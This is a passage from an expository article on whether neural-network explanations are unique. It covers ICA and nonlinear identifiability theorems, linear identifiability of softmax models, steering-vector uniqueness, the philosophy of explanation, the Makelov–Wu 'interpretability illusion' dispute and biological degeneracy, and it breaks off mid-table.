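The runs agree far more than they would by chance, but they don't find the same components. The figure for whole components looks especially low partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions, and 0.52 × 0.48 is about 0.25. An average also can't show whether a few components recur exactly while the rest differ.

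The number of components VPD uses is more stable than their identity. When the researchers varied the number available eightfold, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000 by a stricter count. Transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate what a layer computes, used more features whenever more were available. Yet transcoders trained in the usual way, to match each layer's activations, agreed better between seeds, with similarities of 0.61 and 0.81 for the two types tested. As with SAEs, this agreement doesn't show that the parts are the network's own.

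All the VPD runs decompose the same fixed weights, so weight symmetries can't explain why they disagree. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all faithful to the network. But the runs may also differ because none fully satisfies VPD's requirements. If better training made the components much more robust to ablation and the runs still disagreed, the case for several equally good decompositions would be stronger.

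## What can identifiability theory prove about learned features?

The experiments with VPD leave open whether a network has a single best set of parts. For some simpler problems, mathematicians can prove in advance whether only one answer exists. These problems involve recovering sources that nobody observes directly, such as the separate voices of two people talking at once, recorded by two microphones. Interpretability researchers face a similar problem if a model's activations are a mixture of concepts such as sentiment and topic.

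### Separating mixed sources

Suppose the two speakers produce signals $s_1$ and $s_2$, and each microphone records a weighted sum of them. In matrix form, $x = As$, where $x$ contains the recordings, $A$ the weights, and $s$ the signals. We know $x$ but neither $A$ nor $s$. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for sources that are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the other.

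Independence is not enough if the sources are Gaussian, with values that follow a bell curve. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain why. If both sources have mean 0 and variance 1, their joint density is

$$p(s_1, s_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\left(-\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{2}\right)$$

which depends only on the distance of the point $(s_1, s_2)$ from the origin. Rotations preserve that distance, so the rotated signals

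$$t_1 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{s_2 - s_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. If $R$ is the rotation, then $As = (AR^\top)(Rs)$, so the weights $AR^\top$ and the sources $t$ account for the recordings exactly as well as $A$ and $s$ do. Longer recordings don't help.

Other distributions lack this symmetry. Suppose each source is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Then one of $t_1$ and $t_2$ is always 0 and the other is $\sqrt{2}$ or $-\sqrt{2}$, so the rotated signals are dependent and ICA can reject them. Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s that linear ICA has a unique solution for non-Gaussian sources, apart from their order and scale.

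### Nonlinear mixtures

Uniqueness disappears again if the mixture can be any smooth, invertible function, $x = f(s)$. Darmois showed this in 1952 with a simple construction. For any two observed variables, define

$$z = P(X_2 < x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1)$$

Suppose $x_1$ is a child's age and $x_2$ is the child's height. Then $z$ is the height percentile among children of the same age. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every age, so $z$ is independent of age. Age and percentile together determine height, so they could be the two independent sources of the data.

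One could also start with height and use the age percentile among children of the same height, or start with some combination of age and height. Each choice gives a different pair of independent "sources". One can also stretch or compress each variable to give it any distribution, so assuming non-Gaussian sources no longer helps. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the result absurd, since any observed variable could count as an independent component.

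Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, generalised the construction and showed how to build families of solutions. With a third variable, one adds its percentile among cases with the same values of the first two, and each further variable is treated the same way. Their 1999 journal article is the usual reference for this result.

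Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) brought the problem to the attention of deep learning researchers in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Many of these researchers were training networks without labels in the hope that each learned coordinate would track one factor, such as an object's colour or size. Locatello and colleagues proved that this is impossible without assumptions about both the models and the data. Hyvärinen and colleagues regard the proof as a slight variation on Darmois's. In Locatello and colleagues' experiments, the training methods produced the properties that their losses rewarded, but without labels there seemed to be no way to tell which trained models had separated the factors well.

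### What a further observed variable adds

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, restored uniqueness by assuming that we also observe a variable $u$, such as the time of a recording or a class label. The data are $x = f(z) + \varepsilon$, where $z$ contains the $n$ hidden sources, $\varepsilon$ is noise, and $f$ never maps two different settings of the sources to the same point. The function $f$ stays the same while $u$ changes the distribution of the sources. For each value of $u$ the sources are independent, and each has a density of the form

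$$p(z_i \mid u) = \frac{Q_i(z_i)}{Z_i(u)}\exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\Big)$$

Here $Q_i$ is a fixed function, $Z_i(u)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\lambda_{ij}(u)$ is the weight on the function $T_{ij}$. For example, the functions $T_{ij}$ for source $i$ might be $z_i$ and $z_i^2$. The $n$ sources have $nk$ weights in total, so each value of $u$ gives a vector of $nk$ weights. The theorem requires $nk + 1$ values of $u$ for which subtracting the first vector from each of the others gives $nk$ linearly independent differences.

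The earlier Gaussian example shows why this helps. With two sources whose variances change, $n$ is 2 and $k$ is 1, so three values of $u$ are enough.

| $u$ | Variance of $s_1$ | Variance of $s_2$ | Covariance of the rotated signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |

The rotated signals pass as independent when $u$ is 0 but not when it is 1 or 2.

The argument also works for nonlinear mixtures. Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof that compares how likely the same observation is under different values of $u$. The density of $x$ includes a complicated factor that depends on $f$, but this factor is the same for every $u$ and cancels. Without noise, the example gives

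$$\log p(x \mid u{=}1) - \log p(x \mid u{=}0) = \tfrac{3}{8}s_1^2 - \log 2$$

With enough data, one can measure the left side, which gives $s_1^2$. The same comparison for $u = 2$ gives $s_2^2$, so $s_1$ and $s_2$ are known except for their signs.

In practice, nobody knows in advance how $u$ affects each source, so the comparisons reveal only mixtures of the functions $T$. If two models fit the data equally well, the theorem guarantees that

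$$T(f^{-1}(x)) = A\,\tilde{T}(\tilde{f}^{-1}(x)) + c$$

where the tildes mark the second model, $A$ is an invertible matrix and $c$ a constant vector. Under mild further conditions, $A$ does not mix different sources. The equivalence class then contains only models that reorder the sources or transform each one separately. The main exception is Gaussian sources whose means change while their variances stay the same, because rotating them gives independent Gaussian sources for every $u$.

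Khemakhem and colleagues tested this on simulated data with five sources and 40 values of $u$. Their method's estimates had an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true sources, while three methods that ignored $u$ failed to recover them. They had also claimed that the theorem covered discrete data, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. The theorem therefore has not been shown to apply directly to text, which consists of discrete tokens.

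### Interventions and sparse changes

ICA assumes independent sources, but many concepts influence one another. Causal representation learning tries to recover both the hidden variables and the causal relations between them. The relations can be ambiguous even when the variables are observed. If two Gaussian variables with variance 1 have a correlation of 0.6, "$x_2$ is $0.6x_1$ plus noise" and "$x_1$ is $0.6x_2$ plus noise" fit the data equally well. Intervening to set $x_1$ distinguishes the two, because $x_2$ responds only if the first is right. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues explain that when the variables are also hidden, researchers typically need data from several interventions, and that the size of the remaining equivalence class depends on which interventions they have.

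Another approach is to assume that few sources change at once. Suppose we have pairs of observations, and one source changes by 1 within each pair. The changes are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the original coordinates, but (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71) in the rotated ones. A method that searches for coordinates in which few values change will select the original ones, even if the sources are Gaussian or depend on each other.

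*Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. Its sparse shift autoencoder encodes the difference between a model's activations on two texts, rather than the activations themselves as an ordinary SAE does. The texts can differ in several unknown concepts at once, so researchers don't have to collect pairs that differ in exactly one.

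If the changes are diverse enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out that this guarantee depends on the data. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method cannot separate them. Ordinary SAEs have no comparable guarantee, since several sparse decompositions can achieve a similarly low loss. This fits the finding that SAEs trained with different random seeds learn different features.

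### Two models with the same predictions

The results so far concern the hidden causes of data. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, instead compared two trained models. Their theorem covers models that compute probabilities with the softmax formula, including GPT-2:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}$$

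For a language model, $f(x)$ is the final representation of the text so far, a list of $M$ numbers, and $g(y)$ is a vector for the candidate next token $y$.

Suppose a second model, with functions $f'$ and $g'$, gives exactly the same probabilities. For any two tokens $a$ and $b$, the sum in the denominator cancels from the ratio of their probabilities. Taking logarithms gives

$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(a) - g(b)\big) = f'(x)\cdot\big(g'(a) - g'(b)\big)$$

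Now choose $M$ pairs of tokens and put the differences between their vectors into the columns of two matrices, $L$ for the first model and $L'$ for the second. Then $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$, and if both matrices are invertible,

$$f'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top f(x)$$

The matrix on the right does not depend on $x$, so a single linear map converts every representation in one model into the corresponding representation in the other.

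The diversity condition requires that some $M$ pairs make both matrices invertible. This takes at least $M + 1$ tokens, a minimum that GPT-2 small easily exceeds, with 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens. But comparing two models only on their choice between "Mary" and "John" gives one number per prompt, which leaves the other 767 dimensions unconstrained.

A small example has two dimensions and three tokens.

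| | $g(a)$ | $g(b)$ | $g(c)$ | $f(x)$ | Scores for $a$, $b$, $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | 0, 3, 1 |
| Model 2 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 0, 3, 1 |

Here the linear map subtracts the second coordinate from the first. If a straight line separates two classes of text in one model, a straight line also separates them in the other. But individual coordinates and angles can change. The perpendicular representations (1, 0) and (0, 1) in Model 1 correspond to (1, 0) and (−1, 1) in Model 2, which are 135 degrees apart. A model's predictions therefore don't determine the cosine similarity of two features.

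Marconato and colleagues removed the diversity condition in 2024. Without it, the linear relation covers only the part of the representation that can affect the relative probabilities of tokens. They also showed that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same next-token probabilities or in none. One such property is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest".

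Real models never have exactly the same probabilities, and Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that a small KL divergence between two models does not guarantee similar representations. Suppose one model gives a rare token a probability of $10^{-6}$ and another gives it $10^{-12}$, while both give some common token a probability of about one half. The KL divergence between the models is then only about 0.00001, yet the natural logarithm of the ratio between the rare and the common token's probabilities is about −13 in one and −27 in the other. The representations have to encode this difference. If such differences vary irregularly from prompt to prompt, no linear map can match the two models' representations.

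Roeder and colleagues found that representations came closer to a linear match with more data, larger networks and further training. But their theorem concerns only the final representation, which the earlier layers could still compute in different ways.

### Are steering vectors unique?

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for instance to make it more polite. Researchers usually compute it by taking the average activation on prompts that ask for polite text and subtracting the average on prompts that ask for rude text. Even if adding the vector makes the model more polite, that alone does not show that it is the model's politeness direction.

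In *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (ICLR workshop, 2026), Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that a model's behaviour does not determine a unique steering vector. For small changes, adding $\alpha v$ to the activations changes the scores of the output tokens by roughly $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ describes how sensitive each score is to each activation. If a direction $v_0$ is in the null space of $J$, meaning $J v_0 = 0$, then $v + v_0$ has the same effect as $v$.

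The argument is correct if such a direction exists, but it may not. The models have around 4,000 activations per layer and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so $J$ could in principle respond to every direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect that it effectively responds to far fewer, but they did not measure this. $J$ also varies from prompt to prompt, while their definition of equivalence requires the same effect on every prompt. Suppose only the first two of three coordinates matter on one prompt, and only the last two on another. Each prompt has a null space, but the two share no direction.

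They also argue from symmetry. One can change the coordinates of a layer, adjust the next layer to match, and transform the steering vector accordingly. As with the changes of coordinates in attention heads, the new vector applies to a rewritten network, so this doesn't give the original network a second steering vector.

Their experiments tested three traits in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each trait, they computed $v$ from 50 pairs of prompts and added random directions perpendicular to it. They then scored the generated text from 0 to 1 with simple rules, such as looking for formal or polite words. The table shows the results for ten random directions. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and values below 0.2 count as negligible.

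| Model and trait | Cohen's $d$, $v$ against perturbed $v$ | Correlation of their scores | Random direction alone, relative to $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 0.075 | 0.285 | 100.4% |
| Qwen, politeness | 0.092 | 0.414 | 100.6% |
| Qwen, humour | 0.072 | 0.044 | 100.5% |
| Llama, formality | 0.096 | 0.192 | 96.8% |
| Llama, politeness | 0.085 | 0.347 | 100.4% |
| Llama, humour | 0.119 | 0.016 | 95.9% |

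The last column is hard to reconcile with Venkatesh and Kurapath's theory, although they take the small differences as confirmation. A direction in the null space should do nothing on its own, yet the random directions did as well as $v$. In the linear approximation, reversing a direction reverses its effect, and a random direction is as likely to point one way as the other, so random directions should have no effect on average. The percentages make more sense if they compare total scores and neither $v$ nor the random directions changed those scores much.

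The other columns are inconclusive. Cohen's $d$ compares two steered texts, so it would also be small if steering had barely worked. The researchers had predicted a high correlation between the scores, but it never exceeded 0.414. They also kept the perturbed vector about as long as the original. Without rescaling, a perpendicular addition that lengthens a vector by 5% leaves it with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the original, so similar behaviour would be unsurprising.

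*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun et al., 2025) provides better evidence that different vectors can steer the same behaviour. It compared vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven types shifted behaviour as intended on average, although the vectors often pointed in different directions. But the effects varied widely and were often the opposite of what was intended, so the vectors may not be interchangeable on individual prompts.

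Venkatesh and Kurapath list four kinds of assumption that could make a steering vector unique:

- The underlying traits are independent and non-Gaussian, and combine linearly in the activations, as in linear ICA.
- The true vector has few nonzero entries, and the measurements are varied enough to find them.
- The trait's effect stays the same across several settings while misleading correlations change.
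- The vectors at different layers are related in a known way.

Testing whether these conditions work in practice was left to future work. Using more varied prompts would also directly help identifiability, since a direction would then have to be in the null space for all of them.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues conclude that successful steering shows only that a vector can influence the behaviour, not that it corresponds to a variable the model itself uses. Better evidence of such a variable would be that the vector works on new kinds of text, leaves other behaviour unchanged, and passes interchange intervention tests as part of a larger algorithm.

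### From hidden causes to visible circuits

Explaining a circuit is a different problem, because researchers can observe everything in the network. They are uncertain about which simplified description to use, rather than about unobserved sources or an unknown mixing function.

Alice's and Bob's explanations of the hand-built XOR network show why criteria from independent component analysis (ICA) may not help. Swapping 0 and 1 in Bob's variables is a harmless relabeling that turns them into "both" and "neither".

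| Inputs | Alice's variables | Bob's variables, relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

If all four inputs are equally likely, both pairs of variables have the same joint distribution. Each variable is 1 a quarter of the time, and the two variables in a pair are never both 1. Any criterion that depends only on this distribution therefore gives both explanations the same score. For example, the two pairs are equally sparse, and a criterion that requires independent variables would rule out both.

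The negative results carry over more easily. Darmois's construction shows that a solution can satisfy a method's objective perfectly without being the only one that does. The same is true of an SAE that minimizes its reconstruction loss or a circuit with a perfect faithfulness score, so uniqueness always needs a separate argument.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues also state which differences remain undetermined, and suggest that the acceptable differences depend on the task. A linear classifier that separates two kinds of text needs the representation to be identified only up to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift). Steering may require identifying only the subspace that contains a concept, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual variables. Researchers can also ask whether SAEs, linear classifiers and other methods find equivalent features,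 without assuming that any of them has found the true ones.

The uniqueness theorems apply to a claim about a network only when their assumptions fit that claim. A sparse shift autoencoder might provably recover sentiment from a model's activations because sentiment varies across pairs of texts in the way the theorem assumes. The model's next-word predictions might still not depend on that information, and testing whether they do would require intervening on the network.

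## Does understanding a network require a unique explanation?

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether their result is a problem. If the goal is to find the algorithm that a network runs, researchers haven't reached it when tens of thousands of explanations pass their tests. If an explanation only has to help someone predict or change what the network does, several may do equally well. Philosophers of science have argued over this choice for decades.

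### The case for one true algorithm

Realists hold that a network implements a particular algorithm, whether or not anyone finds it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a view of this kind in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use "ur-explanation" for the ideal account of how a network gets from input to output using its learned structures. A researcher's explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at every layer, whereas ordinary faithfulness concerns only outputs.

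Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main argument adapts the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument for scientific realism. Satellite navigation relies on the theory of relativity, and its success would be a miracle if relativity were badly wrong. They argue similarly that because networks predict new data accurately, their internal representations probably correspond to real features of the world. They also argue that if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations layer by layer and holds up under interventions, it is probably close to the ur-explanation.

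They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, which doesn't follow. An explanation's success is evidence that it is true only if false explanations rarely succeed. In one small XOR network, about 45,500 explanations passed the circuit-first tests, so passing them is weak evidence that any particular explanation is true.

Explanatory faithfulness is harder to achieve, and Alice's and Bob's explanations of the hand-built XOR network both fall short of it. Alice's two variables are 0 when both inputs are 0 and when both are 1, although the hidden activations are (0, 0, 0) in one case and (1, 1, 1) in the other. Bob's variables don't show which of the inputs is 1. An explanation that lists all three neurons would be faithful, and it might be unique, but it wouldn't simplify anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and goals,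 including how much precision they need. Their realism therefore allows several good explanations of one network, provided that each is a true summary of the same computation.

Non-identifiability is most serious for realists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a true algorithm may exist, but researchers can recover it only with evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives.

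### Rival theories and rewritten ones

Philosophers call this problem the underdetermination of theory by evidence. Kyle Stanford's encyclopedia article *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* (2023) distinguishes two forms. The holist form, associated with Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine, arises because nobody can test a hypothesis on its own. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the hypothesis or in some other assumption behind the prediction. The rotated AND network, for example, failed the interchange test because of the mapping, not the algorithm. In the contrastive form, the evidence supports two competing theories equally well.

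Méloux and colleagues give the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics as an example of the contrastive form. Take a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$. The Lagrangian version describes its state by position $q$ and velocity $\dot q$, and the Hamiltonian version by position and momentum $p$:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}m\dot q^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}kq^2, \qquad H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac{1}{2}kq^2$$

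The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian descriptions of a mass on a spring both lead to the same equation of motion, $m\ddot q = -kq$. Because $p = m\dot q$, one can also translate every state from one description into the other without losing information. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes them two notations for one theory. Jill North's *The "Structure" of Physics* (2009) argues that they attribute different structure to the world, while Thomas Barrett's *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics* (2019) concludes that the answer depends on how one formulates each of them.

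Explanations of a network often conflict. The readings of an output neuron as NOT A and as B AND NOT A conflict because a single swap refutes one of them. Two circuits with different edges also conflict if each is supposed to be the whole mechanism, because they imply different results from removing those edges.

Alice and Bob are a more interesting case. Suppose we set the three hidden neurons to any combination of 0 and 1, and round any value of Alice's or Bob's variables that falls outside this range. Their explanations then amount to

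$$\text{Alice: } (h_1 \wedge \neg h_3) \vee (h_2 \wedge \neg h_3) \qquad \text{Bob: } (h_1 \vee h_2) \wedge \neg h_3$$

where $\wedge$ means AND, $\vee$ means OR and $\neg$ means NOT. These formulas are equivalent, just as $ac + bc$ equals $(a + b)c$, so both explanations predict the right output for all eight combinations. But Alice's variables can't be converted into Bob's. When both of hers are 0, his may be (1, 0) or (0, 1). Each explanation leaves out something that the other keeps, so they are two partial summaries of one computation rather than rivals or notational variants.

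### Is prediction and control enough?

Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it serves its purpose. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that a good theory only has to be right about what people can observe, and that an explanation answers a why-question, whose meaning depends on context. For example, "Why did GPT-2 output 'Mary'?" could mean "rather than 'John'" or "rather than 'the'", and the two questions have different answers. Van Fraassen was cautious about things nobody can observe, such as electrons. But researchers can read every activation in a network, so pragmatists in interpretability mostly judge explanations by how well they help predict and control the network.

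Geiger and colleagues partly accept this view in their work on computational explanation. If the aim is to explain one fixed behaviour of one network, they find it hard to see what anyone could want beyond perfect control. But that is almost never the aim, because researchers want to know what a network will do on new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child can say whether two pairs of pictures are alike in the same way, and we explain this by a general procedure for comparing pairs. The child should then also be able to do the task when arrows replace the faces in the pictures. If the child can't, the explanation was wrong or too broad, however well it fitted the original task.

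Two explanations that do equally well on current tests may make different predictions on new inputs, which gives even a pragmatist a reason to choose between them. Narrowing the purpose can instead leave more explanations tied. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that if some explanation answers every question perfectly, removing questions may increase the number of explanations that do so but cannot reduce it.

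### A disputed illusion

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued that control over a model can create a false sense of understanding. They examined distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses training to find a direction in a network's activations. Swapping activations along this direction should change the output as an algorithm predicts.

Makelov and colleagues describe a toy network that takes a number $x$, stores it in three hidden units as $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Only $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output, which doesn't depend on $h_1$. They call $h_2$ dormant because it is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

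| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base, with h₃ from the source | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base, with the sum h₁ + h₂ from the source | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last swap works as well as the one before it, although $h_3$ keeps its old value. It takes a difference between base and source that exists only in $h_1$ and spreads it to $h_2$, which does affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the swap activates a dormant pathway instead of revealing the one the network uses.

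They then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, using as the variable whether the correct name comes first or second in the sentence. They ran DAS on the hidden activations of the MLP in layer 8, which seemed to contribute little to the task, and on the residual stream just after that layer. They measured how much of the correct name's lead each swap removed and how often the answer flipped. Removing more than 100% of the lead puts the wrong name ahead on average.

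| What they swapped | MLP: lead removed | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: lead removed | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus the part that later components ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Makelov and colleagues removed the part of each direction that cannot affect later components, which for the residual stream are the three name movers. The MLP direction then lost most of its effect, while the residual stream direction lost little. They even found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random ones.

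Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". Several of them had developed DAS, and they regard such directions as simple facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that the test for illusions would classify $h_3$ as one. When they removed the part of the $h_3$ direction that does not affect the output, the swap moved the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

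That figure depends on the vector's length. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues did not rescale it, although a swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. With the length restored, the output reaches 5. But the suspicious direction then gives 5 too, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. So the test can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network, and Wu and colleagues are right to distrust it there. It is more informative in GPT-2, whose MLP has 768 outputs.

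Wu and colleagues also interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find anything, since interchange accuracy was around 85% in one of their own studies. They warn that the lead is a misleading measure. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often carry the same signal, so three components with an effect of this size could together flip the answer.

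Méloux and colleagues describe the reply as pragmatist, meaning that the DAS explanation remains useful because it still predicts and controls the model's behavior. Wu and colleagues do judge explanations by how much control they give over the model. But the MLP direction also does badly by that standard, so neither side thinks this direction explains how GPT-2 does the task.

In the toy network, where control is perfect, the disagreement is harder to resolve. Both papers show that rotating the hidden layer's coordinates can make the suspicious direction a unit of its own. The network then computes $x - x + x$, with three copies of the input, two of which cancel. As in mechanics, each description translates fully into the other, so no experiment can distinguish them. Makelov and colleagues admit that a "true" explanation is hard to define, but they doubt that GPT-2 works by cancellation,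 because their argument would then imply cancelling signals in every MLP layer between two communicating components. They also object to coordinates that mix attention heads with MLPs, because the two seem to do different jobs.

A pragmatist can reject the misleading explanation of the toy network because it makes a false prediction, without settling what is true. Someone who saw only the last swap in the table might conclude that the network stores its input in $h_1$ and $h_2$. That explanation lets them control the network in the swap, but it also leads them to expect the network to fail if both units are set to zero. The output would still be $x$, whereas setting $h_3$ to zero would reduce it to 0.

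### Different questions

Pluralists hold that several explanations can be right because they answer different questions. Stephen Kellert, Helen Longino and Kenneth Waters defend this view in *Scientific Pluralism* (2006). Longino's example is research on human behaviour such as aggression, where geneticists and researchers who study upbringing divide up the possible causes differently. Each group treats as background what the other measures, so their results don't simply add up to a complete account. Angela Potochnik argues in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that scientists deliberately simplify or distort some causes to bring out the pattern they care about, and that different interests call for different simplifications.

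Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues criticise the search for a "One True Decomposition" of a neural network in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). A biologist may treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues suggest that the same is true of the features found by sparse autoencoders. Larger dictionaries often split one feature into several narrower ones, which looks like a defect only if one assumes that there is a single correct list of features.

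This is a reasonable answer to disagreements about the level of detail, and it fits Alice and Bob fairly well, because her variables show which input is on, while his distinguish "neither" from "both". But it doesn't solve the problem that Méloux and colleagues found. They fixed the behaviour to be explained and the standards for explaining it, so their competing explanations answer the same question. If one implies that a swap will give 1 and another that it will give 0, at least one is wrong, whatever anyone's interests are. Two autoencoders that differ only in their random seed also answer the same question.

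*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lets researchers choose which questions an explanation should answer, which forms it may take and how to score it, but treats the resulting score as a fact about the network. Several explanations may still tie for the best score, and whether this matters depends on where they differ. Someone who wants to know whether the XOR network will return 1 after a change to its hidden neurons can use either Alice's explanation or Bob's, but if they want to know what a neuron does in a case where the explanations differ, they don't yet understand that part of the network.

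### What biologists did about it

Biologists often find different structures that do the same job. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally called this degeneracy in *Degeneracy and Complexity in Biological Systems* (2001), and distinguished it from redundancy, in which identical parts do the same job. Degenerate parts, unlike identical ones, may also do different things in other circumstances. In the genetic code, different triplets of bases specify the same amino acid, and in the immune system, different antibodies can bind to the same target. Edelman and Gally argued that degeneracy is widespread because natural selection both favours it and depends on it.

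In *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder modelled the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of nerve activity that moves part of the stomach in lobsters and crabs. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a circuit with three types of cell, varying the cell properties and connection strengths. About a fifth produced a similar rhythm, and roughly 450,000 matched recordings from real lobsters on every measure the study used, though some of these had very different connection strengths from each other.

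This result concerns many networks with one behaviour, and each simulated circuit had its own known parameters, so it does not prove that a single network has no unique explanation. A closer parallel is two neural networks that compute the same function by different means, such as the Clock and Pizza networks for modular addition. Degeneracy within a single animal is more like overdetermination.

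In response, neuroscientists changed their methods but kept looking for mechanisms. Jorge Golowasch, Marder and colleagues had already shown in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (2002) that averaging the parameters of several working model neurons can produce one that behaves differently from all of them. Marder and Adam Taylor later recommended, in *Multiple Models to Capture the Variability in Biological Neurons and Networks* (2011), that researchers build populations of models and study what the successful ones have in common. The warning about averages also applies to circuits in language models. A majority vote across repeated searches worked well for the copying circuits in Pythia, as one would expect if each search found a noisy version of the same circuit. If the searches had found different mechanisms, the vote might have combined pieces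 that don't work together.

Patients who have lost only one of two brain systems that are each sufficient for a task can still do it, so studying them can miss causes, just as ablating single components can. In *Degeneracy and Cognitive Anatomy* (2002), Cathy Price and Karl Friston therefore recommended looking for patients with damage to both systems, and combining patient studies with brain imaging to see which areas are active when a patient still succeeds.

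## Which extra requirements narrow the candidates to one?

Like neuroscientists, interpretability researchers can gather more evidence by running more tests on a network. They can also accept fewer kinds of explanation, or train networks in ways that should leave fewer candidates.

### Queries, candidates and errors

The framework in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes these options easier to compare. An interpretability task consists of a distribution $\mu$ of queries about the network, a class $\mathcal{E}$ of allowed explanations, and a measure $D$ of error. One query might be "What does GPT-2 output on this sentence if head 10.7 contributes nothing?" The expected error of an explanation $e$ is

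$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(N),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

where $q(N)$ is the network's actual answer to query $q$ and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that $e$ predicts. The task is identifiable if only one explanation in $\mathcal{E}$ has the lowest expected error, harmless differences aside.

Familiar scores fit this scheme. For example, IIA is $1 - L_\mu$ when the queries are interchange interventions and $D$ is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. Identifiability therefore depends on the task as well as the network, so one network can have a unique explanation for some queries but not for others.

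Suppose at least one explanation answers every query correctly. Each new query is another condition an explanation must meet, so it can shrink the set of exact solutions but never enlarge it. Enlarging the class of candidate explanations may add exact solutions, and the existing ones remain.

Neither rule holds when no explanation is exact, as is usual in language models. Suppose two circuits have errors of 0.1 and 0.2, and we add an equal number of queries on which their errors are 0.2 and 0.1. Both now average 0.15, so the new queries create a tie. Enlarging the class can also break a tie if the new candidate is better than all the old ones.

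### Two pathways and a symmetry

The paper's minimal example is a network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Nodes A and B both copy X, and the output is A OR B. A candidate circuit is any subset of the two nodes, with the others set to 0, so intervening on a node outside the circuit doesn't affect the circuit's output. If X is 1 half the time, the circuits differ from the network this often:

| Circuit | No intervention | A set to 1 | A set to 0 | B set to 1 | B set to 0 |
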